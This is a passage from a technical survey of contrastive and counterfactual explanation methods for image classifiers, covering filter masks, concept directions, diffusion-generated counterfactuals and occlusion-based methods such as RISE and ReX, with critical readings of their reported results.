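These additions depend less on the photograph than one might expect. In the invented network, raising the neck filter is the cheapest way to get "flamingo" from any picture the network calls a spoonbill, because that filter's weight for the flamingo exceeds its weight for the spoonbill by the most. The photograph only determines how large the addition must be. With 200 classes the other species complicate the choice, but it still says a good deal about the two classes' weights and rather less about the picture. (It also depends on the scale of each filter, which a designer can change without affecting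 any output.)

### What happens when the filters are switched off

The main experiment used a standard set of photographs of 200 bird species. The network correctly classified 99.0 per cent of its training photographs and 69.5 per cent of 5,794 test photographs. For each of five species, Tariq and colleagues collected the minimum correct filters from all its test photographs and switched them off together. They then measured recall, the share of the species' photographs that the network still labelled correctly. For comparison, they switched off about 40 filters at random.

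| Species | Recall before | Recall, selected filters off | Recall, random filters off | Number of selected filters | Overall accuracy, selected filters off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-winged blackbird | 93.3% | 30.0% | 93.3% | 31 | 67.6% |
| Bronzed cowbird | 73.3% | 3.3% | 73.3% | 43 | 67.4% |
| American redstart | 80.0% | 23.3% | 76.7% | 33 | 66.0% |
| Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow | 53.3% | 0.0% | 56.7% | 44 | 67.7% |
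| Myrtle warbler | 53.3% | 6.7% | 40.0% | 37 | 67.7% |

The network clearly relies on these filters to recognise the species, but random filters are an easy comparison to beat. Anyone with the weights can list the 31 filters with the largest products $w_{P,c}\,g_c$ without training anything. A better test would check whether disabling the filters chosen by the learned mask harms recognition more than disabling those 31.

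Tariq and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that the selected filters represent features exclusive to each species. The fall in recall means that the network correctly classified 19 fewer of the 30 red-winged blackbirds in the test set. Overall accuracy fell from 69.5 to 67.6 per cent, or by about 110 photographs, so about 90 of these show other species. Those 90 could be spread thinly over the other 199 species or concentrated in a few close relatives of the blackbird. The recall of the bronzed cowbird after the blackbird's filters were switched off would show whether those filters separate the two species.

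One result suggests that some do not. Filter 147 was among the minimum correct filters for nearly every red-winged blackbird in the test set, and it was also a leading filter in the explanation of why another photograph showed a bronzed cowbird.

Keeping the selected filters and switching off the rest is even weaker evidence, because those filters can be enough for P even if the network did not rely on them. One blackbird photograph kept its label with a probability of 99.8 per cent when only 13 filters were left on. But when Tariq and colleagues applied the blackbird mask layer to the whole test set, leaving an average of 16 filters on, the network labelled 99.1 per cent of the photographs as red-winged blackbirds, although only about one in 200 shows that species. By removing the evidence for every other bird, the mask can produce that label from almost any picture.

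The number of filters also depends partly on the chosen value of $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 4 cut the average from 21.9 filters to 11.4, but the cross-entropy loss rose from 0.34 to 0.97, meaning the network became much less confident in P.

Tariq and colleagues also compared the marked regions with the body parts that distinguish each pair of species, according to labels that people had attached to the photographs. When the rival was the runner-up, the minimum correct filters found 10 per cent of the distinguishing parts, SCOUT 8 per cent and Grad-CAM 7 per cent. When the rival was a random species, the figures were 5, 2 and 3 per cent. The filters come first both times, but they still miss at least nine parts in ten. The answer key has gaps too. For the blackbird and the cowbird it lists only the eyes and omits the wings, which Tariq and colleagues point out themselves. Such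 small differences on such a measure are a poor basis for ranking the methods. (Users rated the filter explanations above both alternatives, which is a separate matter from whether they are correct.)

### Whether a real photograph could produce the altered responses

A more basic objection to the additions to the minimum incorrect filters is that the add-on raises the filters' averages after all the convolutions, and its loss does not require that any photograph could produce the new values. Filters overlap in what they detect, so a real red eye might raise a dozen of them and lower a few others. If no picture can raise the selected filters alone, the explanation describes a state that the network never enters.

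Tariq and colleagues tested their additions by editing a photograph of a red-winged blackbird that the network had labelled correctly with a probability of 99.9 per cent. The add-on had selected filters for the bronzed cowbird's red eye and for the bluish tinge on its wings, and adding to the filter responses directly raised the probability of "bronzed cowbird" to 99.9 per cent. Painting the eye red did not change the label, but adding a bluish patch to the wing changed it to "bronzed cowbird" with a probability of 53 per cent. Both edits together raised that probability to 82 per cent.

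They then returned to the blackbird that the network had taken for a myrtle warbler. Thirteen additions gave the correct label with a probability of 91 per cent, and two of the leading filters responded to a red spot on the wing. This bird's spot was orange, and replacing it with a red one gave the correct label with a probability of 96 per cent.

The edits show that the filters identified changes that matter in real pictures, evidence that many explanations cannot offer. But they only partly answer the objection. The edits cover only two photographs, and in the first they had much less effect than the additions. The filters were not measured again after each edit, so it is unclear whether they rose by the predicted amounts or whether others changed too. The bluish patch might also have worked by hiding some of the blackbird's plumage, which a grey patch of the same size could have tested.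 The most persuasive evidence for this internal method comes from editing a photograph and resubmitting it, which requires access only to the scores.

*Faithful Counterfactual Visual Explanations (FCVE)* (Khan, Tariq and colleagues, 2024) turns the altered responses back into pictures. It trains a decoder, a second network that reconstructs an image from the classifier's last convolutional layer, and then gives it the altered responses. A handwritten 7 became a 9, and a T-shirt became a long-sleeved pullover. On a standard measure of realism, where lower is better, the pictures scored 0.50 for digits and 2.02 for clothes, while the best of four other methods scored 22.83 and 62.31. However, FCVE's pictures differed more from the original images than those of the other methods, and a counterfactual is supposed to change as little as possible.

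A decoder trained only on real images may draw a plausible 9 from responses that no image could produce. Feeding the drawn 9 back into the classifier and checking that it returns "9" with roughly the responses the add-on specified would rule this out, but Khan and colleagues report no such check. Small grey images of digits and clothes are also much easier to reconstruct than photographs of birds.

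### From filters to concepts

Many filters do not match any feature that people can name, and a network may spread one recognisable feature over several filters. Other researchers therefore look for concepts, which they usually represent as directions in the space of filter responses. Each direction is a fixed combination of many filters.

Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, first explain single classes. For a class A, they collect up to 60 photographs that the network labels as A and take the responses at each position of a hidden layer. They use an attribution method to find the positions that support A. They then reduce the responses at those positions to six patterns with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates many lists of numbers as sums of a few shared ones. To illustrate each pattern, they find the image crop that matches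 it best.

Their test is to join the six crops into one picture and see whether the network labels it A. With the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a common network, this worked for 94.1 per cent of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It worked for 71.0 per cent when they used only crops from photographs that the network had not labelled A. For example, the network labelled six joined crops as a basketball, though it had labelled the photographs they came from as a balloon, a racket, a rugby ball and so on. With an earlier layer, whose concepts may be easier for people to interpret, the figures were 56.3 and 30.0 per cent.

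To contrast A with B, they train a linear classifier to separate the hidden-layer responses that support A from those that support B. For the response vector $x$ at one position, the classifier computes $z = w\cdot x + b$, which is positive on A's side. They replace $x$ with $\max(z,0)\,x$ and extract six patterns as before. This removes positions on B's side and gives the most weight to those furthest on A's side. Unlike with minimum correct filters, the choice of B affects which evidence the method selects.

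The Alaskan malamute and the Siberian husky look alike, and the concepts for each breed on its own were also similar, mostly noses, eyes and ears. Given the joined crops for the malamute, the network assigned "Eskimo dog" a probability of 0.37 and "malamute" only 0.14. The crops from the contrast with the husky raised "malamute" to 0.50. Three of the six new concepts were dog feet on grass, grass alone and what appeared to be the tops of human heads.

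Herdt and Otero Baguer tested for a bias by pasting a person into 60 photographs the network had labelled as huskies. The average probability of "husky" fell from 0.377 to 0.265, while that of "malamute" rose from 0.203 to 0.265. Filling the same area with black gave 0.342 for "husky" and 0.189 for "malamute", so covering part of the picture does not explain the rise. However, the person came from a photograph the network had labelled as a malamute, and the pasted area may have carried over other traces of that photograph. Pasting in several people, some from husky photographs, would show whether the person or these traces caused the rise.

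A network for finding tumours in stained tissue had a similar problem with basal cell carcinoma and trichoblastoma, which look much alike to doctors. The concepts for each tumour alone were nearly the same. Contrasting them brought out the epidermis, the outer layer of skin, and white gaps inside the tumour. The epidermis makes medical sense as a difference, since only the carcinoma is ever attached to it. Masking the 20 per cent of pixels that most favoured trichoblastoma raised the average prediction for carcinoma from 0.013 to 0.408. Masking the pixels that most favoured carcinoma lowered both predictions, so the contrast had not found what the network needs to recognise trichoblastoma.

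The large-scale test is less encouraging. Herdt and Otero Baguer started from photographs of B and moved the hidden-layer responses towards A along the direction that the linear classifier had learned. They tried ten distances and kept the best. The label switched to A with an average probability of at least 0.1 in 34.3 per cent of the pairs for ResNet50, and in 79.5 per cent for a version trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. They drew the pairs at random, so most were probably much less similar than the malamute and the husky. The test checks only the direction, so the six concepts that a user would see could still misrepresent it.

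### A second photograph for comparison

In *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification*, Kaidashova, Finzel and Schmid (2025) use another photograph as the second case that Lipton's difference condition requires. They trained VGG-16 to distinguish teapots from vases. For each teapot, they pick the correctly labelled vase whose internal representation is most similar. They then use a form of relevance propagation to score each of 512 filters for both pictures, and the explanation lists the filters that appear for only one of them. This changes the question from why the network labelled a picture a teapot rather than a vase to why it labelled one picture a teapot and another a vase. The answer can also depend on which vase the search finds.

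To measure how long the explanations were, they sorted the filters by relevance and divided them into four groups, each holding a quarter of the total relevance. The median explanation had about 17 filters in the most relevant group and about 40, 78 and 100 in the next three. They conclude that more relevant concepts give simpler explanations. But the grouping makes this almost inevitable, because it takes fewer strong filters than weak ones to make up a quarter of the total. Seventeen filters is also a long explanation where a person might just say "spout", especially as naming the filters is an optional extra step.

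Turning the picture upside down changed the length of the explanations significantly only in the least relevant group, while random noise changed it in all four. According to the results section, noise shortened the explanations, but according to the discussion, it lengthened them, so the only safe conclusion is that the explanations are unstable. The study did not test whether the network relied on the listed filters.

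### Erasing named concepts

Canizales and colleagues define concepts with words, so the concepts don't need to be named afterwards. They use CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions as vectors in one shared space. Averaging the vectors of many captions such as "a photo of a forest" gives a direction for "forest". They learn one linear map from a classifier's internal representation into CLIP's space and another back. In CLIP's space they can erase any of 150 to 300 concepts, then map the result back and rerun the classifier's final layer.

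One of their three ways of erasing makes the smallest change to the vector $z$ that sets the chosen concepts' scores to zero and leaves the others as they were:

$$r = z - C\,G^{+}(C^\top z - t), \qquad G = C^\top C$$

The columns of $C$ are the concept directions, $t$ contains the target scores after the erasure, and $G^{+}$ is a generalised inverse, which exists even when concepts overlap completely.

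They look for abductive and contrastive explanations. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that keeps the prediction P when everything else in the vocabulary is erased, much like the minimum correct filters. A contrastive explanation, in their sense, is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction to any other class. For one group of deer photographs, "forest" alone was enough to keep the label, and erasing "rack" and "industrial" together changed it. "Industrial" had a negative score, meaning that the pictures pointed away from it, so the absence of a concept can count as evidence here.

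With 300 concepts there are far too many sets to test, so the search assumes that restoring an erased concept never turns the prediction away from P. When Canizales and colleagues added random concepts to abductive explanations, the prediction stayed the same in 53 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the network and the task. Abductive explanations are therefore not always sufficient. Contrastive explanations do not need the assumption, as long as the search also checks every smaller set.

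The experiments tested ResNet18, VGG19 and CLIP itself on everyday objects and satellite images. A single picture could have hundreds of explanations, but ten or fewer were enough to cover every picture in most of the groups, such as all the deer the network labelled correctly. Explanations with one or two concepts applied most widely. The coverage figures are somewhat inflated, because Canizales and colleagues had already left out pictures whose label stayed the same when the whole vocabulary was erased.

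Some of the most common explanations made little sense. For CLIP, "fairy" and "coal" each explained the label "annual crop", and one explanation of "ship" combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". Such concepts could reveal a real bias in the network, or they could be translation errors. VGG19 had the least sensible explanations and the worst translation. In one check, translation into CLIP's space and back was alone enough to raise its score for "wings" from 0.003 to 0.33, and erasing the concept lowered the score only to 0.19. Before blaming the classifier for an odd concept, a researcher would have to change that feature in real photographs and see whether the label changes too.

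## Showing what would have to be different in the image

Changing a feature in a photograph and resubmitting it to the network tests an explanation, but the changed photograph, called a counterfactual, can also be the explanation. A counterfactual for "why spoonbill rather than flamingo?" might show nearly the same bird with a long, curved neck, and the network would label it "flamingo".

The picture shows the absent feature directly, so nobody has to name it, as they would in an explanation that uses concepts. In *CDeepEx*, Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues argue that the only unbiased explanation of a classification is the full sequence of calculations, which is too long for a person to follow. Any shorter explanation has to be expressed in some medium, and they prefer natural-looking images because people understand them and the network takes images as input.

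Pictures are also easy to check. Finding one may take gradients or thousands of queries, but a single query with label-only access shows whether the network returns Q. No single query could refute a heat map in this way. The query does not show that the change is the smallest possible or that every part of it was necessary. Feghahati and colleagues note that a picture exposes a fault in the network if its label changes for a reason that makes no sense. If the change does make sense, the network may still have other faults, because many other pictures would change the label too.

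### Early methods

In medicine, a pertinent negative is a symptom whose absence supports the diagnosis. Cough, cold and fever could mean flu or pneumonia, but a patient without sputum or chills most likely has flu. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018). Their pertinent positives are a minimal set of pixels that is enough on its own for the network to assign the label P, much like the minimum correct filters of Tariq and colleagues. Their pertinent negatives are a minimal set of additions that would change the label. For one handwritten 3, the pertinent negative was a small horizontal line at the top, which would have changed the network's label to 5.

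To find the additions $\delta$ to an image $x$, they minimise

$$c\,\max\Big\{s_P(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq P}s_k(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\Big\}+\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\gamma\lVert x+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

$s_k$ is the network's score for class $k$. If the scores are logits, the difference in the first term is the margin between P and the highest-scoring other class. The term falls until that class's score exceeds P's by $\kappa$, then stays constant. The next two terms keep the additions few and small. The last term uses an autoencoder (AE), a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on real digits reconstructs unfamiliar shapes badly, so a large error means the altered image does not look like a real digit. For pertinent positives, the search instead keeps P's score above the others and uses only what is already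 in the image.

The objective does not name Q and accepts whichever class overtakes P. It allows only additions, so it could not remove a spoonbill's flat bill while adding a curved neck. It also needs a pixel value that represents the absence of content. Black works for white digits on a black background. For colour photographs, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest the median or most common value, which is harder to defend because a patch of that colour is still image content.

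They call the classifier a black box, meaning only that it is opaque. Their search requires internal access because it repeatedly follows the gradient of the objective, which is backpropagated through both the classifier and the autoencoder. As with the gradient contrasts, access to the classifier's scores would be enough in principle.

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), Goyal and colleagues look for what would change a photograph's label to Q, using a second photograph that the network already labels Q. They divide the feature maps of both photographs into cells, one for each position in a convolutional layer, and look for the fewest cells to copy from the second photograph into the first to change its label. A greedy search tries every possible swap, keeps the one that raises Q's probability most, and repeats. This search needs no gradients, but it needs the layer's activations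 and the ability to run the remaining layers on altered activations.

Someone who can only query the network cannot check the result directly, because it is a set of feature maps and the network takes images as input. They could paste the corresponding patches of pixels into the photograph and submit that. But each cell in a feature map responds to an area of the image that overlaps its neighbours' areas, so the edited photograph might not produce the same features.

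Wang and Vasconcelos's SCOUT avoids the search. At each position it multiplies together the attribution for P, the amount by which the attribution for Q falls short of its maximum, and an attribution for the network's confidence. The product is high only where the photograph supports P, does not support Q and makes the network confident. SCOUT then swaps P and Q, repeats the calculation on a photograph of Q, and shows the two regions side by side. The viewer has to infer that the first bird would have been a Q if its marked region had looked like the one marked in the second photograph. SCOUT reads activations and gradients but does not alter the photograph, so again there is no altered picture to submit to the network.

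CDeepEx does produce a picture, by searching the inputs of an image generator. The generator $G$ turns a short list of numbers, the latent code $v$, into a realistic image. Feghahati and colleagues first find the code $v_0$ whose image comes closest to the photograph $x$. They then look for the nearest code at which P and Q tie:

$$\min_v \lVert v-v_0\rVert^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad \log p_P=\log p_Q \;\text{ and both exceed every other } \log p_k \text{ by at least } \varepsilon$$

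The probabilities are for the image $G(v)+x-G(v_0)$, which restores the details of the photograph that the generator missed. Without the second condition, the search could end at an image that the network assigns to a third class. On handwritten digits, the explanation for "4 rather than 9" was the gap at the top of the 4.

The search needs gradients, but nothing else from inside the classifier. It ends where the two classes tie, so the logit margin there is zero. Someone who can see the scores can confirm this with one query, but someone who can see only the label would have to alter the image slightly more before the label changed.

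### Steering a diffusion model towards the rival class

Most recent methods use a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture by removing a little of the noise at a time. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie introduced this approach in 2022 with DiME. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses a faster version, which works as follows.

1. Add random noise $\epsilon$ to the photograph, enough to hide the details but not the layout. The noisy picture is $n_\tau=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_\tau}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_\tau}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_\tau$ sets how much of the photograph remains.
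2. Estimate the clean picture that the noisy one would lead to. The classifier learned from clean pictures and is unreliable on noisy ones.
3. Give the estimate to the classifier and compute a loss $L$, which is low if Q is probable and the picture still resembles the photograph. Compute the gradient of this loss.
4. Remove a little noise, shifting the result against the gradient: $n_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu(n_t)-\Sigma(n_t)\nabla L,\ \Sigma(n_t)\big)$. Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and variance that the diffusion model predicts for the next picture. Return to step 2 until no noise is left.

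The diffusion model keeps the picture realistic while the classifier's gradient moves it towards Q. DiME obtains each clean estimate by running the denoising to the end. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, estimate that this takes around 1,800 steps per picture. MaskDiME computes the estimate in one step and is over 30 times as fast as DiME.

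By itself, this shortcut changed the label of only 55.2 per cent of the faces when the task was to add or remove a smile. Making the guidance eight times as strong changed every label but left visible artefacts. MaskDiME therefore also limits each step to the regions where the classifier's gradient is largest, starting from the top 5 or 10 per cent of pixels. This made the pictures much more realistic.

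Guo and colleagues also tested three pairs of ImageNet classes: sorrel horse and zebra, Persian and Egyptian cat, and cougar and cheetah. MaskDiME changed the label to the intended class in 99.7 to 100 per cent of cases. DiME never did, and FastDiME, a faster successor to DiME from 2024, did so in 14 to 20 per cent.

Two further methods from the same university are faster. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the noise at one level and refines the picture up to 15 times, stopping once Q reaches a probability of 0.85. It made 1,000 pictures in 6.37 minutes, about a third of the time MaskDiME took, but its generator first needed 8.5 to 20.4 hours of training for each collection of images. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) works on a compressed version of the photograph and reports a 2.5-fold speedup over MaskDiME without any extra training. It changed the label in at least 99.9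 per cent of cases on the same ImageNet pairs.

*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) needs internal access to the classifier only while training the generator, when it uses the classifier's gradient. It pairs each training image with a similar one from another class, and the generator learns to turn the first into the second. A loss from the classifier helps ensure that the label changes. After training, the generator can transform a new photograph without any guidance.

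Success rates near 100 per cent are a poor measure of how good the explanations are, because a search that follows the classifier's gradient towards Q should reach it. Many of the tests also involve only two classes, such as smiling and not smiling. "Why P?" and "why P rather than Q?" are then the same question, so these tests cannot show whether the methods respond properly to a specified alternative class.

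### Finding the picture from predictions alone

*Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) presents TIME, a method that does not use the classifier's gradients, weights or scores. It relies on Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates pictures from captions and represents the words of a caption as lists of numbers. Jeanneret and colleagues can therefore add a new "word" by adjusting a new list until captions with that word reproduce a given set of pictures.

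One method learns a word for the general look of the data from the classifier's whole training set, then a word for each class from the training images the classifier assigns to it. To change a photograph's label from class P to class Q, it adds noise to the photograph using a caption that contains P's word, then removes the noise using a caption that contains Q's word, while steering away from P. If the label does not change, it tries again with more noise or stronger guidance.

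This method needs label-only access to the classifier, with one query per training image and one per attempt, but it also needs the training images, which an outsider may not have. A more basic weakness is that the new words capture whatever the images in each group have in common, whether or not the classifier relies on it. If most of the pictures labelled "flamingo" contain water, the altered spoonbill may be standing in water too. Two classifiers that labelled the training images identically would yield the same words, even if one recognised flamingos by the neck and the other by the water.

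TIME performed worst on street scenes, where the classifier predicts whether a car should stop or move forward. It changed the label in 81.8 per cent of scenes, compared with 100 per cent for MaskDiME, and altered most of each picture. Some of the changes were still informative, such as removing red lights and adding motion blur to turn "stop" into "move".

Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, need the classifier's scores but not its training images. They use a generator whose latent code, typically 512 numbers, describes the content of a picture. They make many small random changes to the code of a single photograph, generate a picture from each changed code and record the classifier's score for it. They then train a small network to predict from a code both the score and how different the picture looks from the original. They use this network's gradient in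 place of the classifier's to find a direction in which to move the code.

The same direction also changed the label for nearly all the other faces. On the age task, directions from five different source photographs each changed the label for about 96 per cent of faces, but they altered the skin, eyes and chin in visibly different ways. The classifier's scores therefore do not determine a single picture of what would have to be different, and a user who sees only one could easily take it for the whole answer.

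*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) needs only the classifier's labels. Its generator learns from images paired with those labels. To explain a new photograph, LeapFactual removes some of the information about the current class from the latent code, adds information about Q, and repeats. Each of these "leaps" takes one query to check how the picture is now classified. Cao and colleagues point out that the classifier could even be a person, which they simulated by using CLIP to label faces as smiling or not. Five leaps changed the label for 70.6 per cent of the faces and 20 leaps for 99.3 per cent.

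The table compares six methods on one collection of celebrity portraits. "Distance" is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of the altered pictures with those of real photographs. "Attributes" is the average number of facial attributes that changed. Lower is better for both. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for smiling and the second for age.

| Method | Access used to find the picture | Labels changed | Distance | Attributes |
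|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | Gradients | 97.0%, 97.0% | 18.1, 18.7 | 2.63, 2.10 |
| MaskDiME, Guo and colleagues | Gradients | 99.4%, 99.6% | 2.51, 4.43 | 1.41, 1.82 |
| FiRe, Zeng and colleagues | Gradients | 99.9%, 99.9% | 1.98, 3.02 | 1.22, 1.46 |
| CLEAR, Zeng and colleagues | Gradients | 99.6%, 100% | 2.18, 4.11 | 1.30, 1.38 |
| TIME, Jeanneret and colleagues | Labels | 97.1%, 89.9% | 10.98, 20.9 | 2.97, 4.19 |
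| Global directions, Sobieski and Biecek | Scores | 97.5%, 96.0% | 7.26, 9.47 | 2.84, 4.51 |

The query-only methods change the label almost as often, but they also change more of the face, particularly on the age task. Internal access explains only part of this difference, because the three methods from 2026 also keep the original photograph outside a mask, which lowers both measures. ACE, another gradient method, also restores most of the original pixels in its final step. When Jeanneret and colleagues removed that step, ACE's distance on the smiling task rose from 3.21 to 26.1, well above TIME's.

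DiME has no mask, so it is a fairer comparison. It changed only slightly fewer attributes than the query-only methods for smiling, but about half as many for age. Gradients therefore seem to help avoid unnecessary changes, though less than the newest results suggest.

### Changes that nobody can see

The usual definition of a counterfactual is the closest picture that the classifier $f$ labels Q:

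$$x'=\arg\min_{x'} d(x',x)\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x')=Q$$

Sevellec and colleagues point out that this objective produces an adversarial example, a picture with a tiny change that makes the network misclassify it. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and high contains 150,528 values. If all of them affect the margin equally and their effects add up, moving every value by one per cent of its range, in whichever direction favours Q, has the same effect as moving 1,505 of them across the full range. The change is often invisible, and a viewer who compares the two pictures then learns nothing.

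The picture does not show which visible features separate a spoonbill from a flamingo. Sevellec and colleagues therefore follow earlier work in also requiring that $x'$ be reasonably probable as a real picture of Q. The autoencoder in Dhurandhar and colleagues' objective and the generators in later methods serve the same purpose. A picture found without this condition could still be defended as a correct answer, because one query would confirm that the network returns Q for it, and no closer picture would do. On this view, the fault lies in the network, which responds to patterns that people cannot see, and hiding that would make the explanation less faithful.

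These safeguards do not fully solve the problem, because a search that follows the classifier's gradient could hide an adversarial change inside a realistic one. The face would visibly smile, but faint alterations around the mouth would have changed the label. A single query cannot show whether the smile or the alterations were responsible. Blurring the altered picture slightly and resubmitting it would catch some of these hidden changes, since faint patterns often do not survive blurring. TIME never follows the classifier's gradient, so having less access makes it less exposed to this risk.

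Another remedy is to train the classifier to resist adversarial changes, so that changing its label requires a visible change to the image. Oueslati and colleagues object that such classifiers are often significantly less accurate. The retrained classifier is also a different network, so a picture that explains its classification may not explain the original's.

### How much of the picture comes from the generator

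Requiring realistic pictures creates a different problem. A generator has learned which features go together in real images, so it may change several when changing one would have been enough to change the classification. Sobieski and Biecek concede that query-only methods are especially prone to irrelevant changes. In one example, their method removed a smile but also altered the person's hair clip, eyes and nose.

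Gradient methods have this problem too. In CLEAR, Zeng and colleagues compared the direction of the classifier's gradient with the direction in which the generator was already moving the picture. The two were often opposed, increasingly so towards the end. Keeping the classifier's full gradient made the pictures less realistic, with a distance of 4.47 on the smiling task instead of 2.18. Removing the opposing part entirely reduced the share of pictures whose label changed from 99.6 to 95.6 per cent. CLEAR keeps between 83 and 89 per cent of the opposing part, so its pictures are a compromise between the classifier and the generator, and some information about the classifier is lost.

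The boundary a classifier has learned between two classes may differ from the true one, so Cao and colleagues designed a second version of LeapFactual that deliberately continues past the learned boundary to a more typical picture of Q. They tested this with a weak galaxy classifier, which they had trained on a fifth of the available data. Adding the more typical pictures to its training set raised its accuracy from 81.1 to 82.4 per cent, while adding the ordinary ones lowered it to 79.7 per cent. The typical pictures evidently contained information about galaxies that the classifier lacked. This makes them useful for training, but it also means they show more than the classifier needed to change its label.

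Feghahati and colleagues reply that a model of natural images imposes less on the result than a translation into words or named concepts. The generator can learn from different images than the classifier did, and researchers can test it separately. Their best evidence is a network they trained to recognise hair colour, which their method showed was actually detecting eye colour. A generator that only reproduced what it had learned about the two classes would have changed the hair.

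People can also test which changes mattered by restoring parts of the original photograph in the altered one and resubmitting the result, which requires only queries. Sobieski and Biecek similarly track how the score changes across a series of pictures between the original and the altered one, then divide the credit for the change among the pixels. In the hair clip example, nearly all the credit went to the teeth and the tip of the nose.

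Restoring parts of the photograph will not reveal a feature that the generator cannot draw, such as a faint pattern of camera noise. If the classifier relies on that noise, the altered picture may still get the label Q through some other change, and the viewer would not learn that the noise mattered.

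## Finding the deciding pixels by hiding parts of the image

Hiding part of a photograph and resubmitting it requires no generator, so the result doesn't depend on what a generator can draw. If the network still returns "spoonbill" when only the bill is visible, the bill is enough for that label. If hiding only the bill changes the label, the rest of the picture is not enough.

The best argument that such queries suffice is that the label to be explained is an output of the network. A claim that certain pixels secured the label is also about outputs, so anyone can test it on the network itself. A heat map depends on a rule for dividing credit, which may not be available for every network design. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods on three networks in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, but their software library could run relevance propagation on only one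 of the networks. Hiding pixels works on any classifier, including proprietary medical systems, which they cite as a reason to do without internal access.

### From random masks to ReX

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced an influential early method that hides random parts of a photograph. Each mask starts as a 7-by-7 grid whose cells are on or off with equal probability. The method enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the photograph and shifts it by a random amount. A pixel's importance for a class is the average score of that class over the masked copies, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each. The experiments used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. One set of queries gives a map for every class. In a photograph of sheep to which ResNet50 also gave the label "cow", the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Covering pixels in the order of these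 maps lowered the probability of ResNet50's chosen class slightly faster than Grad-CAM's order did (0.108 against 0.123 on the deletion measure, where lower is better).

RISE needs scores, and it uses many queries on regions that don't matter. ReX, a tool from Chockler and colleagues, needs only the winning label and uses the result of each query to decide what to hide next.

1. Cut the photograph into four rectangles at random positions. Submit a copy for every combination of visible rectangles, with the rest masked. There are 15 combinations, and one of them is the whole photograph, which leaves 14 to test.
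2. Give each rectangle a degree of responsibility. Find the smallest combination that contains the rectangle, keeps the label P and has no rectangle to spare. If it consists of $m$ rectangles, the responsibility is $1/m$. A rectangle that belongs to no such combination gets zero.
3. Cut the rectangles in a successful combination into four again and repeat. If the label needs two rectangles together, keep one fully visible while cutting up the other, then swap them. Stop when a piece has fewer than ten pixels or when all four pieces have the same responsibility.
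4. Spread each piece's responsibility evenly over its pixels. Start again from a new random cut, 20 times by default, and add up the results.
5. Rank the pixels by their totals. Starting from a fully masked picture, reveal them in that order until the network returns P.

(The published pseudocode for step 2 counts masked rectangles rather than visible ones, which does not match the paper's formal definition. The steps above follow the definition.)

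The last query in step 5 returned P, so the revealed pixels are enough to produce the label with that masking value, though they may not be the smallest such set. A 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels and therefore $2^{50{,}176}$ possible sets of pixels, and Chockler and colleagues prove that finding an exact answer is intractable. The number of queries ReX makes grows at most linearly with the number of pixels.

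One example applies ReX to a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of the middle of it. The responsibility map was crude after one round. Further rounds produced a peak on each side of the person, and by the hundredth the higher peak was around the rear tyre. That tyre alone was enough for ResNet50 to return "bus", while the front tyre was enough only with a small piece of the rear one. A photograph can thus contain several sufficient sets of pixels, and ReX can extract more than one from the same map.

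Chockler and colleagues compared methods by ranking the pixels with each one and applying step 5 to the ranking. The table gives the average share of an ImageNet photograph that had to be visible to the network. LIME, another query-only method, fits a simple model to the network's responses to masked copies.

| Network | ReX | Grad-CAM | LIME | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 3.3% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 10.3% |
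| ConvNeXt-Large | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| ViT-B/32 (not convolutional) | 16.9% | 62.8% | 22.5% | 33.6% |

The comparison favours ReX, which builds its ranking by checking whether a masked picture keeps its label, and step 5 tests the same thing. Grad-CAM's coarse map was not meant to pick out a minimal set of pixels. Still, ReX came out slightly ahead of Grad-CAM on the two convolutional networks even though it sees only labels. It was not much slower, taking about six seconds per picture including step 5, while Grad-CAM took about four, nearly all of it on that step.

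### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

A set of pixels can be enough for a label without being needed for it. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, therefore separate the two conditions. Write $x_S$ for the photograph with only the pixels in $S$ visible, and $x_{-S}$ for the photograph with only those pixels masked. If the network $f$ labels the whole photograph P, then

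$$\text{sufficient: } f(x_S)=P \qquad \text{necessary: } f(x_{-S})\neq P \qquad \text{complete: } f(x_S)=P \text{ and } f(x_{-S})\neq P$$

In each case the set must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside it meets the same condition.

These definitions ignore how confident the network is, so a sufficient set can keep the label at a much lower probability. ResNet50 labelled one photograph "washbasin" with a probability of 0.60. The sufficient set kept that label with a probability of only 0.04, which can still be the highest among a thousand classes. Kelly and Chockler therefore add a threshold $\delta$ and require the visible pixels to give P at least $\delta$ times its original probability. They also look for a "1-complete" set, which is complete and reproduces the original probability to four decimal places. The adjustment pixels are those they have to add to a complete set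 to make it 1-complete.

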